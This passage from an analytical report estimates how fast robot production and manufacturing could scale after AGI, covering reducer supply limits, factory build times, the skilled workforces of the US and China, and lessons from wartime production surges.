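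A comment on the Effective Altruism Forum, posted with Moorhouse's interview with Binder, *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?* (2026), says the calculations show that an industrial explosion is possible but show very little about how likely it is. That seems fair, because *The AI Industrial Explosion* assumes full automation and says that whether it will happen depends on technology rather than economics.

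Binder responds to concerns about slow adoption by arguing that a few years of delay would be small compared with the uncertainty about when AGI will arrive. This is reasonable if the question is whether an industrial explosion will ever happen. Delay matters more to which country would lead, because a country that adopted the technology three years sooner could cancel out most of the head start estimated above.

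The model also has an error in the other direction, because it starts from the American economy of 2017. By the time AGI arrives, companies will probably have automated more of their work and moved more investment into capital goods, so the changeover would begin from a better position. Binder leaves both effects for later work because they depend on guesses about how fast AI will spread.

### A planner's best case

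The model's planner knows the whole future and makes no mistakes, while real investors would have to guess which industries will be short of capacity. Binder expects prices to allocate resources in much the same way as the planner. Investors would outbid other buyers for machinery and construction workers, physical goods would become more expensive, and owners would restart idle factories because production would be more profitable.

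Prices can direct machinery to the right buyers fairly quickly, but machine makers may be slower to expand in response. A company that makes large transformers won't build a second factory unless it believes demand will last. If it expects a bubble, it may prefer to raise its prices and let customers wait. The recent doubling of technology firms' spending shows that money can move fast when investors expect large profits. Wachter and Wachter also warn that these firms risk bankruptcy if profits don't grow to match, a risk that would make a cautious supplier hesitate.

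Governments could remove some of that risk by guaranteeing orders, as they often do in wartime, but they also make expensive mistakes. The world's surplus of steel mills has grown alongside continuing subsidies, and the planner in the model would never have built so many. Those mills might be useful in a physical takeoff, but similar subsidies could leave a country with too many furnaces and too few power plants to run them.

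## How fast could robot factories and parts supply expand, and where?

Binder's models treat a robot as a blend of machinery, electronics and vehicles, so they can't show whether a particular part would run short. *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?* (Denain and Rivière, 2026), a study for Epoch AI, examines robots directly. It estimates how many of each type factories made in 2025, how fast output was growing, and how much faster other industries grew after a sudden jump in demand. It then works out which parts and factories a large expansion would need.

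These estimates are for an expansion run by ordinary human managers, engineers and workers, and they mostly leave out the possibility of robots building robots. They therefore apply to the period just before a physical takeoff, when people would still have to make the first generation of capable machines.

### Output in 2025 and 2026

| Type of robot | Made in 2025 | Doubling time, 2022–2025 trend |
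|---|---|---|
| Humanoids | about 16,000 | 6 months |
| Quadrupeds (robot dogs) | about 81,000 | 10 months |
| Robot arms | about 570,000 | 98 months |
| Wheeled robots, mostly vacuum cleaners | about 33 million | 42 months |
| Drones | about 16 million | 33 months |

If humanoid output kept doubling every six months, factories would make about 75 million in 2031. Denain and Rivière don't trust this trend. Going from a few hundred robots to a few thousand is much easier than going from 500,000 to a million. Most buyers also want humanoids for research or marketing, because the robots can't yet do much useful work, and that demand could run out long before it reached millions. Quadrupeds are a better guide, because their makers have gone from a few thousand robots a year to 81,000 by selling to customers who use them for inspection, security and surveillance.

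Sales in 2026 support these doubts about humanoids. Counterpoint Research (2026) counted more than 22,000 humanoids shipped in the first half of the year, over 60% of them for entertainment, research and the production of training data. Another 13% went to manufacturing and 5% to warehouses and logistics, or about 4,000 robots in total. Factories install about 300,000 industrial robots every six months. Another 16,000 humanoids shipped in the third quarter, according to DIGITIMES's *全球人形機器人3Q26出貨量突破1.6萬台 中國雙雄穩居市佔領頭羊* (2026), and most of the growth came from shops, theme parks and public spaces.

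Even so, growth has barely slowed. If the fourth quarter only matches the third, the total for 2026 will be about 54,000, which implies a doubling time of roughly seven months.

Nobody knows exactly how many humanoid robots are shipped. For the first half of 2026, ChinaTechNews' *Humanoid Robot Shipments Surge in China* (2026) lists one estimate of 19,100 worldwide and another of over 30,000 for Chinese companies alone. TechNode (2026) reports an estimate of about 13,000 for 2025, a fifth below Denain and Rivière's estimate.

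Estimates put China far ahead in humanoid robot shipments but differ on its share. The research firm IDC attributes 77.9% of first-half shipments to China, according to Gasgoo's *IDC* (2026), while GDN Online (2026) reports a Smart Analytics Global estimate of over 97%. IDC is probably counting robots sold in China, while Smart Analytics Global is probably counting robots from Chinese makers. If the 97% estimate is right, companies in all other countries combined shipped fewer than 600 humanoids in those six months.

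### Why reducers would run short first

An electric motor spins fast but with little force, so each major joint of a robot needs a reducer to slow the rotation and increase its force. Robots use three main types, including planetary and cycloidal reducers. In a planetary reducer, the motor turns a small central gear, which drives several other gears around the inside of a toothed ring. A cycloidal reducer has a disc that wobbles inside a ring of pins and rotates slightly with each wobble.

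The third type, the strain wave or harmonic reducer, is compact enough for wrists and fingers. The motor turns an oval plug, which presses a thin steel cup outwards against a rigid ring with slightly more teeth than the cup. If the cup has 200 teeth and the ring 202, each turn of the plug shifts the cup by two teeth, so the motor turns 100 times for each turn of the joint.

Denain and Rivière divide the world's yearly output of each part by the number one robot needs. A humanoid in their parts list has six planetary reducers and four cycloidal ones. Manufacturers make about 3 million planetary and 2 million cycloidal reducers a year, which is enough of each type for about 500,000 humanoids, and they make enough of the other parts for more.

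| Part | Humanoids a year from today's supply |
|---|---|
| Planetary reducers | 500,000 |
| Cycloidal reducers | 500,000 |
| Strain wave reducers | 1 million |
| Torque sensors, which measure the force at a joint | 1.25 million |
| High-resolution encoders, which measure its angle | 1.25 million |
| Planetary roller screws, which turn rotation into a straight push | 1.5 million |
| Lead screws and ball screws | 2.5 million each |
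| Motion controllers | 3.75 million |
| Servo motors | 4.5 million |

Cameras, batteries, wiring and bearings are so plentiful that robot makers could buy ten or even a hundred times as many as they do now. Bearings may be less plentiful than that, since many of the tens of billions made each year are presumably too crude for a robot's joints. The figures for motors, sensors and screws probably understate supply, because manufacturers publish little about their output.

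These ceilings assume that humanoid makers get the entire supply, which they won't. The ceilings for quadrupeds imply that each quadruped uses four planetary reducers, so the 81,000 made in 2025 took about a tenth of world output. If an average industrial arm has six joints and each uses a cycloidal or strain wave reducer, arm makers take about a quarter of those two types. Demand for arms has also built up an industry that makes the scarcest part, which may be one of the more useful legacies of the installed base.

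More dexterous hands would reduce the number of humanoids that the present supply of reducers could support. Tesla's current design for its Optimus humanoid has about 50 actuators in each hand, and Denain and Rivière estimate that hands this complex could at least triple the number of reducers per robot. If the number rose from the 22 in their basic humanoid to 66, and all the additional reducers were strain wave reducers, present supply would be enough for only about 210,000 robots a year. Finger reducers are also much smaller than the usual kind, so existing production lines may not suit them.

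Denain and Rivière are not very worried about this, because warehouse work and light manufacturing don't require full dexterity and software can often make up for a simple gripper. Their argument is less reassuring for a physical takeoff than for the robot market, because a takeoff would also require robots to do the assembly work that FANUC still gives to people.

### Who makes reducers, and how fast they could make more

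Makers cut the teeth of a reducer in steel, harden the parts and finish them to tolerances of a few micrometres. The cup in a strain wave reducer is especially hard to make, because it bends with every turn of the motor and must not crack. But working to micrometres is much easier than making chips, which requires nanometre precision and clean rooms.

Japanese companies have long led the market for reducers, above all Nabtesco in cycloidal reducers and Harmonic Drive Systems in strain wave ones. Chinese competitors are catching up by accepting lower profits and investing heavily. Schmidt and Xu (2026) report in *China Could Dominate the Physical AI Future* that Leaderdrive, based in Suzhou, is now one of the largest makers of strain wave reducers, and that another company, Eyou, has opened the first automated production line for humanoid joints, in Shanghai.

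Chinese reducer makers, robot makers and their customers are in the same manufacturing clusters, so they can test and change a design much faster than Japanese suppliers whose customers are far away. China is less dominant in some of the parts that would run short next. McKinsey puts China's share of capacity for encoders and position sensors at 40%, compared with 30% for Japan and 15% for Germany. Schmidt and Xu write that China still depends on foreign suppliers for advanced servo motors.

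Current expansion plans would at least double reducer output by 2028 and quadruple it by 2030, according to Denain and Rivière. They consider a 10- to 30-fold increase plausible if demand jumped, though this estimate is a judgement rather than a calculation. Such an increase would support 5 to 15 million humanoids a year and require reducer output to double every seven to eleven months for three years.

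Humanoid shipments in the third quarter of 2026 were equivalent to about 64,000 a year. At the present pace, they would double three more times by around the middle of 2028 and reach the limit of 500,000 a year set by the supply of reducers. If reducer makers have doubled their output by then, shipments would reach the new limit only about seven months later.

### How long it takes to build a robot factory

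A new factory in China usually takes 10 to 12 months to build. Denain and Rivière think 6 to 9 months is realistic when demand is huge and money is not a constraint, since Tesla's car plant in Shanghai took eight months from groundbreaking to trial production. Similar projects in most Western countries take two years or more. But an American company can refit an existing car plant in 6 to 10 months, so refits are the obvious first step in the West, though they save little time in China.

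Suppose two countries decide on the same day to build robot factories, and each country's capacity doubles every year after its first factory opens. If the first factory takes 6 to 9 months to open in one country and 24 in the other, the faster country is 15 to 18 months ahead and has 2.4 to 2.8 times the capacity once both are producing. If the faster country builds at China's usual speed, the ratio is a little over two. If the slower country starts by refitting existing factories, it is at most four months behind and the ratio falls below 1.3.

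Refits work only until the suitable car plants run out. After that, slow construction would delay every new round of factories. If a country with eight-month building times doubled its capacity every year, the same industry with two-year building times would double only every 16 months. This estimate uses the earlier formula for construction delays and assumes that the average component waits half the building time. After five years the first country would have grown 32-fold and the second about 13-fold, and the gap would keep widening. By this measure, building speed matters far more than China's lead in robot arms.

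But the gap might not last that long. If robots and AI managers did the construction work, they could work through the night in any country. Legal and planning delays would be harder to remove.

### What opened in 2026

Tesla provides a good test of the refit estimate. The last Model S and Model X cars left its factory in Fremont, California, in early May 2026, and workers removed the old production lines in 46 days, according to IT之家's *特斯拉46天拆除Model S/X产线，为Optimus机器人量产铺路* (2026). By 21 October, about five and a half months after the last cars left, Tesla had started early production of Optimus in the same space. That is just below Denain and Rivière's range.

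But Elon Musk, who runs Tesla, expects the line to take "a year, maybe longer" to reach its designed capacity of a million robots a year, according to *Tesla begins humanoid production in California* (Owens, 2026). The robot's design is still changing. Tesla's engineers haven't solved the problems with its hands, and they doubt the reliability of their custom gears, according to *Tesla pushes Optimus deliveries to late 2027, says hands still a problem* (Lambert, 2026). Tesla also plans to keep 10,000 to 20,000 robots to practise tasks and collect training data, so many of the early ones won't do productive work.

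Tesla gave no output figure for Optimus in its third-quarter report and left its capacity blank (易, *Optimus开始生产，马斯克却给人形机器人降温了*, 2026). In early December, Musk said Optimus could reach large-scale production around the fourth quarter of 2027 (EconoTimes, *Tesla’s Optimus Could Reach Large-Scale Production Around Q4 2027, Musk Says*, 2026).

Tesla is also building a new plant in Texas. *Tesla's Optimus Ramps Up* (CTB with Zhou Zhou, 2026) describes a cleared site in late March and a mostly complete steel frame by September. Putting up the frame is evidently not why Western projects take two years. Tesla still has to install and test the equipment, which Denain and Rivière consider the more important part of the work.

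| Plant | Country | Progress | Output a year, planned or implied |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tesla, Fremont | United States | Early production in October 2026 | 1 million |
| Tesla, Texas | United States | Steel frame mostly up in September 2026 | 10 million in the long term |
| UBTech, Liuzhou | China | Opened in September 2026 | 10,000 |
| Agility, RoboFab | United States | Making 150 to 500 a year | 10,000 |
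| Figure, BotQ | United States | Reached one robot an hour by spring 2026 | 8,800 if it ran non-stop |

Chinese companies make almost all the humanoids that customers receive, although the United States would soon dominate production if companies met their plans. By Counterpoint's count, AgiBot shipped about 9,700 in the first half of 2026 and Unitree more than 7,000. Figure had built just over 350 of its latest model by May, according to Robotics & Automation News (2026), although it had cut the time per robot from a day to an hour in less than four months. Koetsier reports in *1X Kicks Off Full-Scale Production of Humanoid Robot Neo* that 1X, another Californian company, has begun full-scale production of a household humanoid and makes nearly every part itself, including the copper coils in the motors. Making parts in-house protects a company from shortages but requires it to build several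 kinds of factory at once.

The Chinese makers currently have spare capacity. UBTech's new plant can make 10,000 robots a year, and the company expects to ship half that many of its main industrial series in 2026. The plant finishes a robot every ten minutes, according to Gasgoo's *One Unit Rolls Off Every 10 Minutes* (2026). At that pace, 10,000 robots take about 1,700 hours, which is less than a working year of single shifts. With enough parts and customers, UBTech could make about 50,000 a year by running the same line day and night.

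UBTech describes the plant as robots building robots. Its humanoids load, stack and carry materials (曹, 2026, *Weltweit erste intelligente Fabrik für humanoide Roboter nimmt die Produktion auf*). Final assembly uses cobots, power-assisted lifting arms and rotating workbenches, which normally help human workers rather than replace them. So the newest Chinese robot plant seems to divide the work much as FANUC does, with people still doing the delicate assembly.

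### How many robots by the end of 2030?

Denain and Rivière imagine that demand jumps at the end of 2027 because robots have become able to do most manual work, and that money is no longer a constraint. Companies spend much of 2028 building capacity, which leaves only about two years of full-speed production before the end of 2030. New Chinese plants and the first refitted Western plants could open by the summer of 2028, but most new Western plants would not open until the end of 2029. The table gives the yearly production rate the world might reach by the end of 2030.

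| | Clearly achievable | Plausible | High end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanoids | 1.5–3 million | 5–10 million | over 15 million |
| Quadrupeds | 2–5 million | 8–15 million | 20 million |

To reach 5 to 10 million humanoids a year by the end of 2030, makers would have to double output every seven or eight months from its rate in the third quarter of 2026. This is close to the present pace, but they would have to sustain it while output grew about a hundredfold. Denain and Rivière get a higher range, 10 to 30 million, when they apply the speed-ups from wartime mobilisation and other demand shocks to present trends. They put more weight on the lower range because it takes account of parts and factories.

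The humanoids and quadrupeds in the table also depend on the same supply of reducers. Ten million humanoids and 15 million quadrupeds would together need 120 million planetary reducers a year, 40 times present output and more than even the most optimistic expansion would provide. The lower ends of the "plausible" ranges, 5 million humanoids and 8 million quadrupeds, would need about 62 million, which expanded production could supply.

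Factory space is less of a problem. Denain and Rivière estimate that a factory can make about 0.09 humanoids a year per square foot, assuming that Agility's plant achieves 60% of its planned output. This is close to the figure for cars. At that rate, ten million humanoids a year would need 110 million square feet, or about 20 plants the size of Tesla's in Texas. UBTech's 14,000-square-metre plant is designed for about 0.07 per square foot, so 0.09 may be slightly too high for a single shift and much too low for a plant that runs continuously.

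Without a jump in demand, growth would probably be much slower. Smart Analytics Global forecasts half a million humanoids in 2030, which implies doubling about every 16 months from its 2026 estimate. Reaching 10 million instead would therefore depend mainly on whether AI makes the robots useful, and only then on parts and factories.

At 5 to 10 million a year, the world would make as many humanoids in 6 to 12 months as it now has industrial robots. A country's current industrial robots would soon be a small part of its robot workforce. Its reducer plants and construction crews would determine how quickly that workforce grew. If the new robots helped build factories and make parts, output would rise faster than estimated here, but Denain and Rivière expect that effect only after the first few waves of production.

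### Could car plants make a billion robots a year?

Benjamin Todd, a co-founder of the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, gives a far higher figure in *How quickly could robots scale up?* (2025). He expects capable robots to cost less than a dollar an hour to run, so demand could reach a billion robots a year. Car companies could meet that demand by converting their plants, as they did to make tanks and aircraft in the Second World War, perhaps in under five years.

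The estimate is based on weight. The world makes about 90 million cars a year at around 1,500 kg each, or 135 billion kg. Todd assumes that converted plants could produce half that weight in robots of 80 kg each. This gives 844 million robots, which he rounds up to a billion.

Raw material would not be a problem. Those robots would weigh 67.5 million tonnes, equal to about 7% of China's annual steel output. But weight is a poor measure of what a factory can assemble, because a car body is largely pressed and welded sheet metal, while a humanoid is mostly joints, each with its own motor, sensor and reducer.

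An estimate based on floor space is much lower. By Denain and Rivière's figures, building a humanoid takes about as much factory space as building a car, although the humanoid weighs only a nineteenth as much. Converting every car plant in the world would then yield about 80 million robots a year. If every plant matched UBTech's pace and ran around the clock, the total would be about 310 million, still far short of a billion.

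Tesla's plans are more favourable to Todd's estimate of a billion robots. The company used to list a capacity of about 100,000 Model S and Model X cars a year at Fremont, and it plans to make a million robots a year in their place. That is ten robots for each car, slightly more than Todd assumes when converting car production to robot production. If Tesla reaches that rate, floor space won't be the main objection to the estimate.

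Parts would be a bigger problem. At 22 reducers each, 844 million humanoids would need nearly 19 billion a year, about 1,100 times what the world makes now and over 200 for every car the plants had stopped making. Car companies and their suppliers already cut gears in huge numbers, and some could switch to reducers, but Todd's calculation doesn't show that they could make this many or make them precisely enough. Tesla's experience suggests that the switch is slow even for one model. Musk said on Tesla's second-quarter earnings call in 2026 that Optimus had no existing supply chain, so the company had to create one or make the parts itself. He said output would stay low for a long time at first because so many of the parts were new.

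Todd asks readers who know about manufacturing whether the conversion is feasible, and accepts that another part, such as a sensor, might be the bottleneck. He calculates that without converting car plants, going from 10,000 robots a year to a billion would take 17 years if output doubled annually. Starting from the 2026 level, it would take about 14. Todd guesses that superintelligent AI could make the expansion 2 to 10 times faster than any in the past, which would cut the 14 years to between 17 months and seven years. Seventeen months is hard to believe, because even at China's best speed it would leave time for only one or two rounds of factory building.

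## What does a skilled manufacturing workforce add?

Until robots can do every step of building factories and machines, people will have to do the steps they can't. A country's starting position therefore includes the number and skills of its manufacturing workers.

American manufacturers employed 12.58 million people in December 2025, according to the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis's FRED series *All Employees, Manufacturing (MANEMP)*. They had added 117,000 by November 2026, according to official figures reported in 每日经济新闻's *美国11月制造业就业人数增加1.3万人 半导体行业增加3000人* (2026), bringing the total to about 12.7 million. The economist Menzie Chinn is sceptical of this recovery. In *A Manufacturing Employment Recovery?* (2026), he points out that the payroll company ADP's count is essentially flat, and that even the official data show very little recovery in blue-collar jobs.

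Chinese manufacturing enterprises employed 104.8 million people at the end of 2023, according to the National Bureau of Statistics of China's *Communiqué on the Fifth National Economic Census (No. 3)* (2024). That is about eight times the American figure, and it covers only registered enterprises and similar organisations. The 2020 population census found 18.1% of Chinese workers in manufacturing, according to Yicai Global's *Almost 20% of China's Workforce Is in Manufacturing, Study Shows*. About 750 million people were in work at the time, so that share would be roughly 136 million. There was a similar gap in 2002, when the official figure was 83 million but Banister's *Manufacturing employment in China* (2005) estimated the true number at about 109 million.

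China's lead is even larger in the industries that a physical takeoff would need first. Its makers of general and specialised machinery employ 14.1 million people, more than all of American manufacturing employs. Electronics firms employ another 10.5 million, electrical equipment makers 8.1 million and metal products firms 7.7 million. Construction companies have 51 million workers, including 3.8 million at firms that specialise in installation.

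China has eight times as many manufacturing workers as the United States but produces less than twice the value added. Its manufacturing value added is roughly $4.7 trillion, or about $45,000 per worker, compared with about $205,000 per worker in the United States. Output per worker is lower in China because its factories have less equipment per person and make cheaper goods.

### The trades a robot industry needs

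Most factory jobs take weeks or months to learn, but a few trades that take years determine how fast a new plant can start production. Machinists set up machine tools and cut precision parts. Tool and die makers build the moulds, dies and fixtures that other machines use to shape parts, so a factory especially needs these workers when it changes its product. Process engineers work out the sequence of steps and the machine settings, and find out why parts come out wrong. Factories also need robot integrators, and maintenance technicians to keep everything running.

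The Bureau of Labor Statistics gives American figures for some of these trades in *Machinists and Tool and Die Makers* and *Industrial Machinery Mechanics, Machinery Maintenance Workers, and Millwrights*. Millwrights install and move heavy machinery.

| Trade | Jobs in the United States | Expected change over ten years |
|---|---|---|
| Machinists | 288,300 (2025) | +1% |
| Tool and die makers | 56,700 (2025) | −9% |
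| Machinery mechanics, maintenance workers and millwrights | 538,300 (2024) | +13% |

Machinists and toolmakers sometimes have to work to within a ten-thousandth of an inch, or 2.5 micrometres, about the precision that robot reducers require. An older edition of the agency's handbook, *How to Become a Machinist or Tool and Die Maker*, says a toolmaker needs four or five years of instruction and practice to become fully trained.

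China doesn't seem to publish comparable figures for each trade. Its labour minister said in September 2025 that the country had 220 million skilled workers, about 72 million of them highly skilled (Cheng, 2025, *Pool of skilled workers widens*). Those numbers cover the whole economy and depend on how officials define skill.

China also has a shortage of skilled automation workers. In 2017 the government forecast that advanced machine tools and robotics would need 9 million people by 2025 and be 4.5 million short, according to ChinaFile's *Human Resources Both Drive and Limit China's Push for Automation*. That forecast is old, but Marketplace's *This school in China trains the workforce behind China's automated factories* (2025) still describes manufacturers as desperate for people who can control and maintain robots.

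In response, the Chinese government recognised "embodied intelligence robot technicians" as an occupation in September 2026, according to Xinhua's *China recognizes 11 new occupations as new industries create fresh roles* (2026). CCPIT, China's trade promotion council, reports that the government's plan for 2026 to 2030 includes subsidised vocational training for more than 50 million people.

### Could AI raise human output tenfold?

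Davidson and Hadshar expect output to rise tenfold while AI directs human workers, which is the strongest reason to think that people matter most at the start. They multiply three factors: about 2 from better individual work, about 3 from better-run firms, and about 2 from people moving from desk jobs to physical ones once AI can do their old work. The product is 12, which they round down to 10.

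In Binder's simple model, with investors still putting in 13% of output, a tenfold gain would cut the time the autonomous sector needs to match today's economy from 4.5 years to about 1.5 years, and a threefold gain would cut it to 2.9 years. Either gain would matter far more than all the world's industrial robots, which saved only two weeks. The difference between the two results is large enough to justify checking whether the gain is nearer tenfold or threefold.

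**Better individual work.** In Forethought's paper, Davidson and Hadshar assume that AI advice could make an average worker as good as the best one in about 700, or three standard deviations above the mean. They cite a study of mostly manual jobs in which a worker one standard deviation above the mean produces 1.2 times the average, so a worker three above would produce 1.6 times. A similar study gives 1.9 times for three standard deviations, which they round to 2.

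The best workers stand out partly because of their methods, which an AI system could teach, and partly because of strength, eyesight, steady hands and years of practice, which it could not. Better technique also helps little on an assembly line that sets the worker's pace. On the other hand, the calculation assumes a normal distribution, in which extreme performers are rare. Another study that Davidson and Hadshar cite measures performance in dollars and puts workers three standard deviations up at 25 times the median. If manual work were like that, a factor of 2 would be far too low, though few factory jobs give one person so much scope.

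*Generative AI at Work* (Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond, 2025) studied about 5,000 customer-support agents at a company that introduced an AI adviser. The system was trained on past conversations and suggested replies while the agents typed. Agents with the adviser resolved 15% more problems per hour on average. The newest and least skilled gained about twice that, while the best gained little. The advice did spread the habits of good workers, as Davidson and Hadshar expect, but it closed only part of the gap. The system was primitive by 2026 standards, but its task was also easy, since an agent can send a suggested reply without any manual skill.

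**Better-run firms.** Productivity varies more between firms than between workers. Davidson and Hadshar estimate from three papers that a firm two standard deviations more productive than average produces 1.7 to 3.7 times as much from the same inputs. They use two standard deviations here instead of three because AI can't quickly improve a firm's equipment.

But the productivity gap between firms reflects all their advantages, including location, patents, customers and machines. Economists also usually measure output in money, so a firm that charges high prices looks productive even if its factory is ordinary. In *Top productivity dynamics*, Amundsen and Poschke (2026) followed around 100,000 firms in Canada and a similar number in several European countries, and found that the most productive firms tend to stay at the top. Their rivals can already hire consultants and poach managers, so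 if the leaders' advantage were mainly good advice, it should be easier to copy.

In *Does Management Matter?* (2013), Nicholas Bloom and colleagues gave randomly chosen Indian textile plants free help from management consultants, who introduced routines such as recording defects, maintaining machines on schedule and tracking stock. Productivity rose by 17% in the first year. The plants had a lot to gain because they were poorly run. AI managers would be cheaper than consultants, would never leave and could run the whole firm instead of advising it, so they could raise productivity by more than 17%. But tripling a firm's output would require much more than adopting the practices of well-run firms.

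There is also some double counting in these two factors, because productive firms are productive partly because they have good workers.

In a standard production function where labour earns 60% of income, doubling the number of people doing physical work raises output by about half if they have to share the same machines. But American factories and building sites stand idle for much of the week, so the new workers could use those machines at night, and output could come close to doubling.

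Manufacturing employs only about one in twelve American workers, so moving another twelfth of the workforce from offices to factories would double the number of manufacturing workers. The industries that matter most, such as machinery making, employ only a small share of manufacturing workers, so their workforce could grow much more than twofold.

Multiplied together, the three factors come to 5 at the low end of Davidson and Hadshar's ranges and 14 at the high end. If advice raised individual output by 30% and firms' productivity by 50%, and extra workers added 50%, the total gain would be about threefold. That seems a better guess for the first few years, since even these gains are larger than those measured in the experiments. In a footnote, Davidson and Hadshar also call it aggressive to apply the sixfold gain from better workers and firms to the doubling time, because new factories are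 hard to build quickly.

These gains might also be larger in China than in the United States. If low output per worker partly reflects poor organisation, AI could improve the average Chinese factory more than the average American one, and China has eight times as many workers to direct. The tenfold estimate therefore favours China's workforce more than America's, provided that China's AI is good enough to direct it.

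### A robot industry needs surprisingly few people

Denain and Rivière also estimate how many people it would take to build and run the 20 or so huge plants that would make ten million humanoids a year. At 2,000 builders per plant, construction would take 40,000 people. Battery factories need about as many operators as builders, and car plants need two or three times as many, so the humanoid plants would need 40,000 to 120,000 operators. Most of these jobs don't require advanced skills, so companies could train people during the year or so that construction takes.

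The upper end of the estimate may be too low. Denain and Rivière note that Agility, an American humanoid maker, plans 500 staff for its 70,000-square-foot plant, and that this ratio would give a total "above the automotive range". For the 110 million square feet they assume, the total would be about 790,000 people, over six times the top of their range. They say a small plant is a poor guide to a large one, but a gap this large shows how uncertain the estimate is. The estimate also leaves out the people who make the motors, reducers and other parts.

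Even 790,000 is only 6% of American manufacturing workers and less than 1% of China's. American employers already have to fill nearly a million openings a year in production jobs, mostly to replace people who leave, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics (2026). Either country could find enough people for a robot industry if the jobs paid well.

Finding toolmakers and machinists would be harder. Suppose the United States needed twice as many of both to double its machinery output in a year with today's methods and working hours. It would have to add about 345,000 people, more than 11 times the roughly 30,400 openings these trades normally have each year. Existing workers would also have to train the recruits.

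### What experience is worth

Some of what skilled workers know is tacit, meaning they can use it but can't fully put it into words. The chemist and philosopher Michael Polanyi wrote that "we can know more than we can tell". A machinist may hear that a cutting tool is about to fail, or feel that a part is slightly loose in its clamp, without being able to write a rule that a beginner could follow. A factory's workers also hold this kind of knowledge collectively, such as which supplier's castings tend to warp or which machine drifts when the building gets hot.

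Economists usually measure what a skilled workforce adds indirectly, through learning by doing, the fall in hours of work per unit as an organisation makes more of a product. The best-known case is the Liberty ship, a standard cargo ship that American yards built by the thousand in the Second World War. Many of the workers had never built a ship, yet the hours needed per ship fell rapidly. Economists long attributed this fall almost entirely to learning, because they believed the yards had added little equipment after they opened.

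Peter Thompson's *How Much Did the Liberty Shipbuilders Learn?* (2001) used wartime records to show that a large part of the improvement attributed to workers' learning was due to the yards' continued heavy investment in cranes, welding equipment and buildings. The yards also gained some of their speed by sacrificing quality, since many hulls cracked. Workers did learn, but by less than the raw figures suggested. This is encouraging for a country with few skilled workers, because it means that good equipment and a simple, standard design can replace some experience.

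Experience can also disappear. C. Lanier Benkard's *Learning and Forgetting* (2000) examines the hours of work that went into each Lockheed TriStar, a wide-body airliner of the 1970s and early 1980s. The hours fell steeply at first, as a learning curve predicts. When Lockheed cut production in the mid-1970s, they rose again, although the company had built more of the aircraft than ever before. Benkard's model explains this by letting experience wear out like a machine. If E is the stock of experience and q is the number of aircraft made in a month, then next month's stock is

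δE + q,

where δ is the share of experience that survives the month. Benkard's estimate of δ is about 0.96, so nearly 40% of the stock is gone after a year without production.

At a steady rate of output, the stock settles at q/(1 − δ), or 25 months of production. By this measure, a country's usable experience depends on what it has made in the last two years or so, and less than a tenth remains five years after production stops. America's long history of machine building would then count for little where the factories have closed, and China's current output would count for a lot. But the estimate comes from one aircraft at one company, where layoffs probably made the forgetting worse. An industry that kept its staff or recorded its methods well might lose much less.

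An AI system that learned a process by watching it could keep that knowledge and share it with every other factory at once. Plants would no longer lose experience when workers retire, or each have to build it up on their own. But the system would first have to observe the skill, and cameras may miss what a machinist feels through a handle.

### When AI guides beginners

Two recent experiments tested whether AI could help people do unfamiliar practical work. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) reports a randomised trial in which 153 people with little laboratory experience attempted a series of biology lab tasks from June to August 2025. One group could use the internet and leading AI models, and the other only the internet. In the AI group, 5.2% completed the core sequence of tasks, compared with 6.6% of the internet-only group, a difference that could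 easily be due to chance.

The AI group did better on four of the five individual tasks. For example, 69% of the AI group succeeded in growing cells, compared with 55% of the other group. Across all the tasks, the researchers estimate that AI made success about 1.4 times as likely on a typical task, with a range from 0.74 to 2.6. That range includes no benefit as well as more than the doubling that Davidson and Hadshar assume for individual workers, although success rates and output per hour are different measures.

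Lab work is a fair stand-in for precision manufacturing, since both require careful hands and noticing when something has gone slightly wrong. The models were general chatbots that helped only when participants asked, and the best models of late 2026 are far more capable. A system that watched through a headset and interrupted before a mistake might do much better.

AI helped more in Anthropic's *Project Fetch* (2025), where the work was mostly technical. Eight employees with no robotics expertise split into two teams, and each team had a day to get a robot dog to fetch a beach ball. Only one team could use Anthropic's AI model, Claude. That team completed seven of eight tasks and the other completed six. On the tasks both finished, the team with Claude took about half as long. Much of its advantage came from connecting to the robot and its sensors. The test is closer to a demonstration than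 a trial, because it compared only two teams and was run by the company that makes Claude. But connecting unfamiliar hardware is much of what robot integrators do, so AI may ease the shortage of integrators well before it can teach manual skills such as fitting a bearing.

### Few skilled workers and better AI

A toolmaker's job divides the same way. The Bureau of Labor Statistics lists duties that AI can increasingly do, such as reading drawings, calculating dimensions and programming machine tools, alongside filing, fitting and smoothing parts by hand. If the first kind of work took up half of a toolmaker's time and AI took over all of it, each toolmaker could produce twice as much. That would give the United States the equivalent of another 56,700 toolmakers without training anyone, but only once. Doubling output again would require more skilled workers, more precise machines or robots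 that could do the fitting.

A country short of skilled workers could avoid some of the skilled work. It could choose robot designs with looser tolerances, buy machines that hold parts more accurately, or import the dies and reducers that it can't make well. Each of these takes time or money, and imports require the exporter's consent. A country with plenty of skilled workers can start building robots without waiting for any of them, and it relies less on AI being good at teaching manual work.

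That advantage would shrink as robots improved, because skilled people would then matter mainly for teaching robots, which doesn't take many people. At 250 hours of demonstration per task, the middle of the range that Rui found in Liuzhou, recording 10,000 tasks would take 2.5 million hours, or a year's work for about 1,400 people. The United States has many times that number of machinists and toolmakers. It would lack teachers only for skills that almost nobody in the country still practises, and for those it would need foreign experts or robots that could learn by trial and error.

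## Have earlier leads in industrial base lasted?

Several industries have had to grow very quickly, some from a large base and some from almost nothing, and a few countries have lost industrial leads that once looked secure. None of these cases involved machines that copied themselves, but they give some idea of how long a head start in factories stays useful.

Denain and Rivière compare how fast output grew before and after wartime jumps in demand. In the table, a growth figure of 2 means output doubled each year.

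| Product | Yearly growth before | Yearly growth after | Doubling time after |
|---|---|---|---|
| US fighter aircraft, Second World War | 1.25 | 2.8 | 8 months |
| US tanks, Second World War | 2.57 | 4.47 | under 6 months |
| Soviet tanks, Second World War | 1.32 | 1.91 | 13 months |
| US synthetic rubber, Second World War | about 1 | 4.65 | 5 months |
| Small drones worldwide, war in Ukraine | 1.11 | 1.32 | 2.5 years |
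| US and EU artillery shells, war in Ukraine | about 1 | 1.7 | 16 months |

In the cases that Denain and Rivière consider most comparable to robots, the yearly growth figure rose by a factor of 1.4 to 2.2. That range excludes rubber, where the factor was more than four, and drones, where it was about 1.2.

Synthetic rubber production grew fastest, but it also started from the smallest base, since the United States had made almost none before the war. A small output is easier to multiply, so we can't tell from growth figures alone what existing factories contributed. The American aircraft industry is a better test because its official historians recorded how long each way of adding capacity took.

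### American aircraft

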